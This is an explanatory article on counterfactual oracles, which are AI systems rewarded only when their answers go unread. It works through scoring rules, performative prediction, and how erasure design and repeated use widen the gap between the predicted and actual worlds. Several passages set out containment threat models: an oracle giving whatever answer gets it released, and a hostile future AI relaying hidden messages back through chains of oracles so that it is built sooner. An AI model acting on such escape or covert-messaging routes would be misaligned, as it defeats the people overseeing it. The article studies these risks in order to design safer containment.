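# Counterfactual oracles under repeated use: how the erasure world drifts away from the actual world

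## How an oracle is made to predict a world where nobody reads its answer

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The idea appeals to researchers who worry about powerful AI systems with goals of their own, because a system with one output channel looks easier to contain than one that acts freely, and good forecasts would still be useful.

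The designers of a counterfactual oracle score it only on the random occasions when nobody gets to read its answer, so it learns to forecast what will happen if the answer goes unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worked out this design in detail in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. No one is known to have used such an oracle at scale. The case for and against it rests on formal models, one small published experiment, arguments among researchers, and comparisons with other tools and forecasts that people came to depend on.

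### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The design addresses a problem much older than AI, which is that a prediction can change the outcome it describes when people act on it. Such a prediction is called performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper reports that a run is likely, more of them withdraw, which makes a run more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when drivers hear that a road is empty and soon fill it.

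The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the argument in its simplest form. If a curve of the outcome against the announced forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal where the two are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. If the curve has jumps, there may be no such point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which every forecast that could be published is wrong, because policymakers impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half,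 and distancing always works.

More often, there are too many true answers. In the bank example, announcing a probability p of a run produces an actual probability of p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true under this rule, and which one the newspaper prints strongly affects whether a run happens.

Rewarding the AI for accuracy does not fix this. Under the quadratic score, a standard measure of accuracy, a forecaster who announces p when the actual probability is q has an expected score of 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)². In the bank example, this formula gives 0.82 for announcing either 10% or 90%. Announcing that a run is certain raises its actual probability to 94.6% and gives 0.892, the highest possible expected score. The best score for a low forecast is about 0.844, at roughly 3%. An AI that maximised its score on published forecasts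 would therefore announce a run. These numbers are specific to this made-up bank, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability that results from announcing it, unless the forecast lies at the extreme edge of the scale.

### Question, answer, erasure, score

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that gives whatever answer brings it the most reward. They assume that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle from confinement, and that release brings the highest reward. Such an oracle will give that answer whatever the question. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer removes this incentive, but it also removes any incentive to answer well. Their design keeps the early shutdown but assigns the reward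 differently.

An episode begins when someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as the price of a share in three months. The oracle produces an answer, o, and a random draw then decides what happens next. On most draws, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that. With some small probability, there is instead an erasure, and no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, takes the true price from a source that the designers fixed in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

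*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same procedure as the toss of a biased coin between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode the answer affects the world, but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle can get a reward in reward mode, but nobody has read the answer, so it cannot affect the outcome. The oracle therefore cannot increase its reward in any episode by steering people.

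This works only if several conditions hold. The automatic scorer must resist tampering. Each episode must stand alone, so that nothing the oracle gains in a later episode counts towards the current one. The draw must be independent of the answer. The question must also have a result that the scorer can look up even though nobody acted on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer carries useful information only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. Finally, people must not put an erased question to a second oracle, for reasons that depend on how much an erasure covers.

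A single erasure can cover a batch of questions, with the scores added together. The oracle's answers can be any length, unlike those of the "low-bandwidth" oracle in the same paper, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be harmless.

### Why the best answer is the expected outcome given erasure

The reward fits on one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure, and I_E is a switch that equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule: a formula that compares the answer with the outcome and gives the highest average score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. The simplest one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². To see that it is proper, split the average squared error in two:

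average of (F − o)² = variance of F + (expected value of F − o)²

The variance measures how far F scatters around its average, and no choice of o can reduce it as long as the answer does not influence F. The second part is zero when o equals the expected value of F. Any strictly convex function g, one that bends upwards everywhere, gives another such rule, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The average score is the height of the tangent to g at o, measured at the expected value of F. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the average score is highest when o equals the expected value.

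The rule determines what sort of number the oracle reports. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error. The two can differ widely. For the volatile asset in the paper's simulation, the median is less than half the mean. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bank will suffer a run, F can be set to 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that its mean is the probability of a yes.

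All of this depends on the answer having no influence on F. Boeken and colleagues point out that most work on scoring rules takes this for granted, and that the classical rules generally fail without it. The switch I_E restores the assumption. Because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, the average reward is

probability of E × average of S(F, o) over the cases in which E happens

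and in those cases nobody has read o, so F cannot depend on it. The first factor does not depend on o either. What remains is an ordinary forecasting problem with an ordinary solution:

o = E(F | E)

In words, the best answer is the expected value of F given that the answer is erased. (The E before the bracket stands for "expected value" and the E inside it stands for the erasure.) An oracle that has learned its task gives this answer every time, including the many times people go on to read it, because it has to answer before the draw. For the newspaper's bank, it would report how likely a run is if its forecast never appears, which is a single number, so it has no choice to make between 10%, 60% and 90%.

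### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits the oracle had to predict. If an erasure happens, the profits are fixed, with the first company earning 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. If people read the prediction, investors and customers respond to it, and each company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. For example, if the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

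The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was which company the question concerned, and it learned only from the erased episodes, since the others gave no feedback. Over training, its squared error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the episodes where people read the prediction.

We can calculate from the rule where the second error settles. For a company that would earn f, a perfectly trained oracle predicts f. Once people read this prediction, the company earns 0.7f + 0.6f = 1.3f, so the prediction misses by 0.3f and the squared error is 0.09f². The average of f² over the profits from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1, and more training does not lower it.

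| Profit if nobody reads the prediction | Oracle's prediction | Profit if people read it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 |

(All rows except the second are arithmetic from the rule in the experiment.)

The first column describes the erasure world, the course of events that the oracle predicts, in which its answer was erased. The third column describes the actual world, in which people read the answer and act on it. The gap is the difference between the outcomes in the two worlds for the same question. For the company in the second row, it is 1.8.

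The oracle answered its own question perfectly, so the gap is not a forecasting error in the usual sense. A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true on publication, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But that forecast would be accurate only because publishing it raises the profit to 10.5, and the design exists to remove this kind of influence.

The experiment confirms only that a network trained solely on erased episodes learns to predict the erasure world, as the derivation implies. The size of the gap is not evidence about real markets, because the experimenters chose the 70% and 60% figures.

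Whether a gap between the predicted world and the actual one matters depends on why someone asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want predictions that defeat themselves. If the newspaper's readers learn that the bank will probably fail unless somebody acts, and the authorities then rescue it, the forecast has served its purpose, however large the gap. The gap is a bigger problem for someone who has to plan around the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world" when the outcome depends on what the reader believes. He would rather have an oracle forecast what happens once people have read its answer, and report a set of probabilities when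 several would hold true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also want forecasts that account for the effects of the system's own answers. They hope that a training process in which those effects never count as reward will keep the system from steering people.

Heitzig's objection holds for any gap, but how much it matters in practice depends on the gap's size. A planner can tolerate 7.8 in place of 6, particularly one who knows roughly how investors respond to forecasts. The experiment keeps the gap at that size because every episode starts from the same 26 profits. But a real company that earned 7.8 because investors had read a forecast enters the next year with money, staff and customers that it would not otherwise have had, and its managers then ask the oracle about the year after. The experiment therefore doesn't show what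 happens to the gap when people consult the oracle for years and build each year on what they did with its earlier answers.

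## One unread answer or all of them: what the erasure covers

The condition that nobody reads the answer does not specify whether the oracle's other answers also go unread. This matters little if someone asks only one question, but a great deal once people consult oracles regularly.

Suppose a company's managers have asked an oracle a question every January for ten years, and in the fourth year they built a factory because of one of its answers. In the eleventh year, they ask what the company will earn five years from then. The horizon, the time between the question and the event that settles it, is five years.

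In a single erasure, only the answer to this question goes unread. The factory exists in the erasure world, and its managers still read a new forecast every January. In a joint erasure, no one reads any oracle's answers from the time the question is asked until the event that settles it. The factory still exists, but its managers run it for five years without any oracle forecasts.

Write E₀ for the erasure of the present answer and E₁ to Eₙ for the erasures of all the other answers due before the question is settled. The best answer is then E(F | E₀) under single erasure and E(F | E₀, E₁, …, Eₙ) under joint erasure. The reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose gives the single version. They allow people to start another oracle on further questions as soon as the previous one has shut down, and nothing in the reward hides those later answers. (With independent draws, chance would also erase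 a few of the later answers, so a pure single erasure is a slight idealisation.)

### When the two worlds part

In both versions the erasure world splits off from the actual world in the eleventh January. It could instead split off ten years earlier, when the managers first used the oracle, and then there would be no factory.

Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents have faced the same choice. A side effect is an unwanted change that an agent makes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. One way to discourage side effects is to penalise the agent for any difference between the actual world and a baseline, which is how the world would be if the agent had not acted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare two such baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In the inaction baseline, the agent has done nothing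 since the start. In the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent has taken all its actual actions except the last.

In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. Its best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it includes the rescued vase from the next step onward.

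The same feature causes trouble in an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), in which an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The paper recommends starting the baseline at the beginning of the task.

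Likewise, when an oracle's erasure world splits off at the present question, whatever the earlier answers caused counts as normal. The factory exists in both worlds, so comparing them cannot show whether building it was a good idea.

A split at first use would show that, but erasures cannot train an oracle to predict such a world. An agent's designers can simulate their baseline in a model of the environment, but scoring an oracle requires the erasure world to actually happen sometimes. Once managers have read the oracle's answers for ten years, no random draw can produce a world in which they never read any.

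The erasure world has to split from the actual world at the present question, because the draw has to come after the answer. This rules out an intermediate date, although one looks more promising. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) suggests a hybrid that restarts the baseline each time the agent earns a reward for its task. An oracle's designers might likewise make one draw every January to cover the whole year, so that a question asked in June would be about a world without answers since January. But by June the oracle could infer from the state of the world whether people were reading its answers that year. If they were, it would expect no reward and have no incentive to be accurate.

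| | Earlier answers | Answers between the question and its settlement | Closest baseline for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single erasure | People read them and built on them | People read all but this one | None of these: the agent would skip one step, then resume |
| Joint erasure | People read them and built on them | Nobody reads any | Stepwise inaction, continued into the future |
| Split at first use | Nobody read any | Nobody reads any | Inaction |

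The middle row has a counterpart because Krakovna and colleagues extend the stepwise baseline with simulated futures in which the agent keeps doing nothing. They do this to catch effects that appear late. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this work, describes a similar "future inaction baseline", in which the agent never acts again.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving a car on a highway stops acting, the car will probably crash. They consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, in which inaction begins when the car is already moving. A joint erasure puts the company in a similar position, because the company keeps its factory but loses the forecasts its managers rely on.

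### Asking an erased question again

People who lose an answer they wanted can ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Suppose that when the erasure E₁ hides the original oracle's answer, people put the same question to a backup oracle with its own erasure, E₂. The original oracle then reports E(F | E₁), the outcome in a world where people have probably read the backup's answer. People wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome without the influence of either answer.

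Under the rule from the experiment with 26 companies, a company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 4.2 plus 60% of whatever forecast people read. The backup oracle is used only after the original answer has been erased, so it predicts 6. If one backup answer in a hundred is erased, the company earns 7.8 in 99 cases and 6 in the other. The original oracle's best answer is therefore the average, 7.78, instead of 6.

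Armstrong and O'Rourke say that re-asking may nullify the design, but that seems too strong for a single repeat. The original oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it still cannot push the outcome towards its own forecast. The backup oracle still describes a world without forecasts.

The damage is greater if people keep asking until an answer gets through. Every oracle in the series is then in the same position, because if its answer disappears, people will read the same answer from a successor. A consistent answer o has to satisfy

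o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o

which gives 10.5, the forecast that comes true because people read it. For the newspaper's bank, the corresponding equation has three solutions, so the design no longer settles which one the newspaper prints.

A ban on repeating questions is hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, expect operators to ask the same question again by rewording it or splitting it into parts. The outcomes used to score the oracle would then come from a world that its predictions on that topic had influenced.

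The company with the factory would re-ask an erased question without trying to evade any rule. A year after an erasure, its managers ask what the company will earn in four years, which is the same profit the erased answer was about. When horizons are much longer than the interval between questions, a ban on re-asking has to cover most of the later questions too, which makes the single erasure more or less a joint one.

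### Oracles that predict each other's readers

Separate oracles can defeat the design even if nobody asks twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. OpenAI's oracle predicts the price in a world where people see DeepMind's forecast but not OpenAI's, and DeepMind's oracle does the reverse. If one oracle gives a forecast that would not come true on publication, the other's best answer is a different forecast, which changes the best answer for the first. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only self-fulfilling forecasts are stable.

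The rule from the 26 companies bears this out. If the two oracles answer a and b about the company that would earn 6, and erasures are rare, then

a = 4.2 + 0.6 × b and b = 4.2 + 0.6 × a

The only solution is for both oracles to predict 10.5. Each oracle is accurate about its own erasure world, but together they produce the kind of forecast the design is meant to prevent. If a single draw hid both answers, each oracle would predict 6.

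The conclusion does not hold for every question. One counterexample uses the stylised epidemic of Boeken and colleagues, where a forecast of many cases prompts distancing that always works, and assumes that there will be many cases without distancing. Oracle A forecasts many cases and oracle B forecasts few. If A's answer is erased, policymakers read only B's forecast and do nothing, so many people fall ill and A is right. If B's answer is erased, they read A's forecast and impose distancing, so few people fall ill and B is right. Neither oracle could do better by changing its answer, yet no self-fulfilling forecast exists. Someone who reads both forecasts learns only that they contradict each other.

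Under single erasure, interacting oracles may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast or on conflicting forecasts. Either way, they don't describe a world without forecasts. How far real oracles' forecasts would depart from that world depends on how well each oracle could predict the other's answer and on how many people act on both answers. No experiment has tested this argument. The obvious remedy is a shared draw, which would require rival companies to hide their answers at the same time.

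### Messages relayed from the future

*Contest*, a 2019 forum thread that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, contains a more alarming argument. One participant proposed that you promise that, if the answer is erased, you will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. You ask the oracle to predict that message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of future disasters.

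The same participant pointed out that a chain of such questions could bring back news from much further ahead, and advised against building one. The chain depends on single erasure. In the world that this week's oracle predicts, people still consult next week's oracle, and if they do so before writing their message, they can include its answer. Next week's answer can contain material from the week after in the same way, so news can travel back any number of weeks, although no oracle predicts more than one week ahead.

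Suppose a hostile AI has taken control at the far end of the chain. It can now write the message, choosing text that will lead people in the present to build it sooner. Each oracle along the way only has to predict accurately. The participant thought that all counterfactual oracles with long answers carried this risk.

When the question asks for a number, such as a share price, the AI needs something like a bargain. It makes the erased forecast come true, or rewards the oracle directly, if the forecast contains a hidden message that would help the AI in the world where people read it. Another participant replied that this works only if the AI is willing to accept a loss in its own world to gain control of a different one. Philosophers call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging, and whether an advanced AI would accept the loss is an open question. A participant also replied that the advice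 against such oracles was too categorical, since using them might still be the best option in some circumstances.

Joint erasure prevents the chain from starting. If people read no oracle in the week after an erasure, their message can contain only that week's news. The draw could hide every answer due within the horizon, or people could choose not to read those answers. One suggestion in the thread is to stop using all oracles for N days after the erasure of an answer from an oracle with an N-day horizon. A hostile AI that appears within that time for other reasons can still write the message, so long horizons remain riskier than short ones even under joint erasure.

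One argument against joint erasure is that it leaves more of the oracles' answers unread. The participant who raised the problem observed that if people depend on oracles to build AI safely, a hostile AI is more likely in a world where the answers go unread, which is the world the oracles predict.

Some uses of oracles also need single erasure. Another entry in the thread proposes scoring the oracle against the answer a person gives to the same question during an erasure, when that person may consult the oracle on smaller questions. Over time, the oracle would learn to predict the answers of a person with an oracle's help. Under joint erasure that person would have to work alone, so the oracle would learn to predict only unaided answers.

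### A predicted world without powerful AI

Even if an erasure hid every oracle's answers, other machines would still make predictions. Rubi and Johannes note that what counts as an oracle is hard to define. Plenty of existing software makes predictions, and some of those predictions have been self-fulfilling, as in the "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading made worse. People without an oracle also have a reason to build one if a question matters enough.

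Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, take this line of thought furthest. They discuss using large language models as predictors, where the user describes some observations and the model predicts what else one would see in a world that contained them. In one option they examine, which resembles an erasure, people commit to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain result, then ask about a world in which it did. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is enough, because other AI systems in the predicted world may be anticipating the model's output, and people may read those systems' predictions instead. They conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI at all. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein are among the five authors, so the paper does not independently confirm the example of the two companies.

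The objection is a good one against single erasure, but weaker against a joint erasure that also covers the other predictors, because a second-hand prediction can affect the outcome only if someone or something acts on it. Joint erasure would not cover systems that act on predictions without anyone reading them, such as trading programs. This matters a lot when the oracle is predicting the price of semiconductors, but very little when it is predicting the height of a river.

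A world without powerful AI is also hard to ask for. Hubinger and colleagues consider describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or a nuclear war has set civilisation back while some safety researchers survive and keep working. But the user can give the model only observations, and a superintelligent AI could have faked them. If the described events are less likely than the existence of such an AI, the model should conclude that the AI probably faked the observations, and it may then predict what the AI would write.

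An oracle that learns from erasures faces a simpler obstacle. Rubi and Johannes point out that it would have nothing to train on, because no random draw can cause a question to be settled in a world where oracles are impossible. They also expect the answers to be less useful. AI safety research from such a world might still be worth reading, but its policies wouldn't show how to delay the deployment of advanced AI, because nobody there would have needed to delay it.

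### What a wider erasure does to the gap

All these arguments for safety are reasons to remove more from the erasure world, but everything removed remains in the actual world. The rule from the 26 companies shows how this affects the gap between the two worlds.

| What people do after an erasure | Oracle's answer | Profit when people read it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask again | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
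| Ask one backup oracle | 7.78 | 8.87 | 1.09 |
| Ask until an answer gets through | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

(All figures are arithmetic from the rule in the experiment, with one backup answer in a hundred erased in the middle row.)

The gap disappears in the last row only because the forecast is self-fulfilling. A ban on re-asking prevents this and restores the full gap of 1.8.

Over a long horizon there are many more answers to remove. For a given set of answers, the gap under joint erasure has two parts:

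actual − joint = (actual − single) + (single − joint)

Each word stands for the outcome in that world. The first bracket is the effect of reading the present answer when people read all the others. The second is the effect of reading the others when this one is missing. For the company with the factory, the second bracket covers every forecast its managers would read over five years, so it could easily be the larger.

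The two parts can partly cancel. If the present forecast makes investors rush into a share and later forecasts calm them down, the gap may be smaller under joint erasure than under single erasure. But the two parts add when each forecast helps managers in much the same way, as the company's presumably do.

Lindner and colleagues describe a further difficulty for baselines, which is that in a chaotic environment a small action can lead to a fundamentally different state from the one that doing nothing would have led to. This is less serious for an oracle that reports an expected value, because even a single unread answer might move a storm from Thursday to Tuesday without necessarily changing the average rainfall. But a decision to close or expand a factory does change the average profit. After a single erasure, the managers can correct such a decision within a year, because they read a new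 forecast the next January, whereas after a joint erasure they have to wait five years.

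## How the gap between the two worlds grows with repeated use

In the experiment with 26 companies, every episode starts from the same profits. Suppose instead that each year's actual profit becomes the profit the company would earn the next year if nobody read a forecast. A company that would earn 6 in the first year if nobody read a forecast earns 7.8, because people read the oracle's forecast. In the second January the oracle predicts 7.8, people read that too, and the company earns 1.3 × 7.8, or 10.14.

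Now suppose the managers start with a long-range question, asking in the first January what the company will earn in the tenth year. In each of the next nine Januaries, they ask about the year ahead. Assume that reading the long-range answer raises the first year's profit by 30%, as reading a one-year forecast would. After the managers have read all ten answers, the company earns 6 × 1.3^10, or 82.7. The gap between this figure and the oracle's long-range answer depends on what the erasure covers.

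| | Oracle's answer in the first January | Actual profit in the tenth year | Gap | Actual profit ÷ answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single erasure | 63.6 | 82.7 | 19.1 | 1.3 |
| Joint erasure | 6 | 82.7 | 76.7 | 13.8 |

Under single erasure, the oracle's prediction assumes that people read the nine later forecasts, so it is 6 × 1.3^9. Under joint erasure, nobody reads a forecast for ten years and the company stays at 6.

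This example is only an illustration, because nobody has published a version of the experiment with more than one round, and the 30% follows from figures that Armstrong and O'Rourke chose. Taken literally, it is absurd, because the 26 companies' total earnings would rise from 325 to about 4,480 in ten years only because people read forecasts. The contrast between the two rows doesn't depend on the 30%, though. Whenever each reading multiplies the outcome by the same factor, the ratio stays at that factor under single erasure and compounds under joint erasure.

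### A rule for the gap

Most effects of a forecast don't multiply in this way, so we need a more general rule. Write d(t) for the gap after t rounds of reading under joint erasure, as a share of the starting value. If d is 1, the actual outcome has moved away from the unread one by the whole of the starting value. Then let

d(t+1) = a·d(t) + k

where k is what one round of reading adds and a is how much of the existing gap carries over to the next round.

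The company's profit after t rounds is (1 + d(t)) times its starting value. Another round multiplies that profit by 1.3, so d(t + 1) = 1.3·d(t) + 0.3, which means a = 1.3 and k = 0.3. Here a is above 1 because each forecast also raises the profits that earlier forecasts brought in.

Starting from no gap, T rounds give

d(T) = k + k·a + k·a² + … + k·a^(T−1)

Each term is the remaining effect of reading one year's answer. The last term is the effect of the answer people read first, which has had the longest time to fade or grow. A single erasure of that answer removes only this term, while a joint erasure removes them all. If a is between 0 and 1, the sum approaches k/(1 − a), so the gap levels off. If a is 1, the gap grows by k every round, and if a is above 1, it grows faster and faster.

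| Carry-over a | Gap after ten rounds, joint erasure | Gap after ten rounds, single erasure | Gap in the long run, joint erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | No limit |
| 1.3 | 12.8 | 3.2 | No limit |

(All figures are arithmetic from the rule with k = 0.3.)

It is hard to tell early on whether a gap will level off. The gap eventually levels off at a = 0.9 and grows forever at a = 1, but after three rounds it is 0.81 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. With ordinary noise, a few years of records would not be enough to tell which case applies.

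Only rounds after the question is asked contribute to the gap, since the two worlds are the same until then. If managers ask only about the year ahead, the gap is 0.3 of that year's starting value in both the first year and the thirtieth. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for long-range questions under joint erasure. Decades of use can widen the gap on a one-year question only by changing k, for example if more investors come to follow the oracle.

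### What carries over from one round to the next

Carry-over is small when people make the decision afresh each time. Drivers who avoid a road because of a traffic forecast choose again the next morning, and the road has not changed. Carry-over can also be negative. If a forecast of a shortage leads shoppers to stock up, they buy less in the following weeks. With k = 0.3 and a = −0.5, the gap oscillates and settles at 0.2, below the effect of a single round.

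Investments, laws and institutions carry over far more. If a forecast leads a company to build a factory that loses 5% of its value each year, a is about 0.95 and the gap levels off only at twenty times k. A law usually stays in force until someone repeals it, so a is near 1. For a to exceed 1, the change has to produce more change, as when a company reinvests the extra profit or a new railway draws in residents, which leads to more trains. A company eventually runs out of customers, workers or capital, and a then falls. The 13.8 in the example is best read as applying before any such limit is reached.

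One forecast can have both temporary and lasting effects. After a flood warning, a town may lay sandbags and remove them a month later. It may also build a levee, which lasts for decades and may encourage people to build houses behind it. The sandbags would make next month's flood damage differ between the two worlds, but only the levee and the houses would matter if the oracle were asked about damage in thirty years.

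How much one reading adds to the gap depends on who reads it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. They measure this influence by "performative power", the largest average change a firm could cause in its users through the actions open to it. Performative power is close to k, and an experimenter can put a lower limit on it by trying one action and measuring the effect. In a simple model they review, two competing firms with interchangeable services each have no performative power, because users can leave. This result is less reassuring for oracles, because if two of them give the same forecast, readers who switch from one to the other still act on it, and the gap when both are erased together is as large as with one.

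### Drift compared with ordinary forecast error

A ten-year profit forecast would usually miss by a wide margin even if nobody read it, so a planner needs to know how much the gap adds. Measured against what actually happens, the oracle's answer has an average squared error of

variance of the actual outcome + gap²

The gap becomes the larger part once it exceeds the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

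Suppose the standard deviation after T rounds is 0.6·√T, in units of the starting value. Noise grows this way if each year brings an independent shock with a lasting effect, because the variances of independent shocks add. With k still at 0.3 and a = 1, the gap is 0.3·T, which equals the standard deviation after four rounds and exceeds it from then on. After ten rounds, the gap accounts for 71% of the squared error. With a = 0.5, the gap never exceeds the standard deviation, because it stays below 0.6 and the standard deviation only grows from its value of 0.6 after one round. After ten rounds, the gap accounts for only 9% of the squared error.

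The pattern is less simple for other values of a. With a = 1.3, the gap overtakes the standard deviation of the noise in the third round. With a = 0.9, it is larger from the eighth round to the eighteenth, then falls below the standard deviation again because the gap has nearly levelled off while the noise keeps growing.

Drift can outgrow the effect of yearly shocks because the shocks partly cancel out, while the effects of reading the forecasts add up as long as they all push the same way. The company's forecasts always raise its profit. If they raised it in some years and lowered it in others, much of the gap would cancel out too.

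The calculation for a = 0.5 also assumes that the effects of reading fade while those of the shocks last forever. A company that loses half the benefit of a forecast within a year would probably also recover from half the damage of a strike in that time. If shocks fade at the same rate as the effects of reading, the standard deviation levels off at 0.69 and the gap at 0.6. The gap still never exceeds the standard deviation, but it now accounts for 43% of the squared error in the long run. A gap that levels off can still spoil a forecast. Under the same assumption with a = 0.9, the gap exceeds the standard deviation from the fifth round on and levels off at 3.0, against a standard deviation of 1.38.

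### Performative prediction without memory

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem since 2020. In their standard setting, developers publish a predictive model, people respond to it, and the developers retrain the model on the new data and publish it again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that in the basic theory, the same model always produces the same response, whatever came before it.

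Take the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, and this time let it start from 6 every year. If the developers always publish last year's actual profit as the new forecast, the company earns 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and approaches 10.5, where the forecast comes true. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance. A theorem in the review gives the general condition. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

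ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of that curve. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The company's ε is 0.6.

A counterfactual oracle would skip these steps and predict 6 every year, so the gap would stay at 1.8. Without memory, a fixed response to forecasts causes no drift. The set-valued oracle that Heitzig proposes would report a range instead of a number. In its interval form, the range runs from the outcome without information to the value that repeated questioning settles on. For this company, that is 6 to 10.5, which includes the actual profit of 7.8.

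### Performative prediction with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added the missing memory. In their set-up, the state of the population after each round depends on the published model and on the state before it:

s(t+1) = Tr(s(t); θ)

The state s is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes, θ is the model, and Tr is a fixed rule that the developers do not know. The rule has sensitivity ε if, for any two populations, the distance between them after one round is at most ε times the distance before, plus ε times the difference between the models deployed on them.

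This has the same form as the recursion for the gap, with ε in place of a. If two populations keep responding to different models until both settle, the distance between them is at most ε/(1 − ε) times the difference between the models. This bound corresponds to k/(1 − a). Brown and colleagues compare two published models, so to apply their result to the erasure world, we have to treat "no forecast" as another option that the population responds to. If we do, the gap stays bounded as long as ε is below 1 and the oracle's answers stay within a limited range.

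Retraining needs a stricter condition, because the model itself also chases the population. Brown and colleagues prove that it settles if

ε·(1 + β/γ) < 1

For squared error this means ε < 0.5, half of what the theory without memory allows. They show with an example that the condition cannot be relaxed. The state is a single number that follows

s(t+1) = 1 + ε·s(t) + ε·θ

and retraining sets θ to the latest value of s. The state then follows 1 + 2ε·s(t), which settles if ε is below 0.5 and grows without limit if ε is above it.

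We can add a counterfactual oracle to the same example by assuming that an unread forecast contributes nothing, so the last term disappears. The oracle then forecasts 1 + ε·s(t) for the next round. Once people read this, the new state is (1 + ε) + (ε + ε²)·s(t), and the state settles over repeated rounds if ε is below about 0.62. Under joint erasure, people can instead ask where the state would settle if nobody read any more forecasts. The answer is always 1/(1 − ε), and if people read that number in every round, the state settles for any ε below 1.

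| Forecast that people read | Settles if | Final state at ε = 0.4 | Final state at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε < 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Oracle's long-run answer, joint erasure | ε < 1 | 2.8 | 6.25 |
| Oracle's answer for the next round | ε < 0.62 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Last actual outcome (retraining) | ε < 0.5 | 5 | No limit |

(The condition for retraining comes from Brown and colleagues; everything else is arithmetic from their example.)

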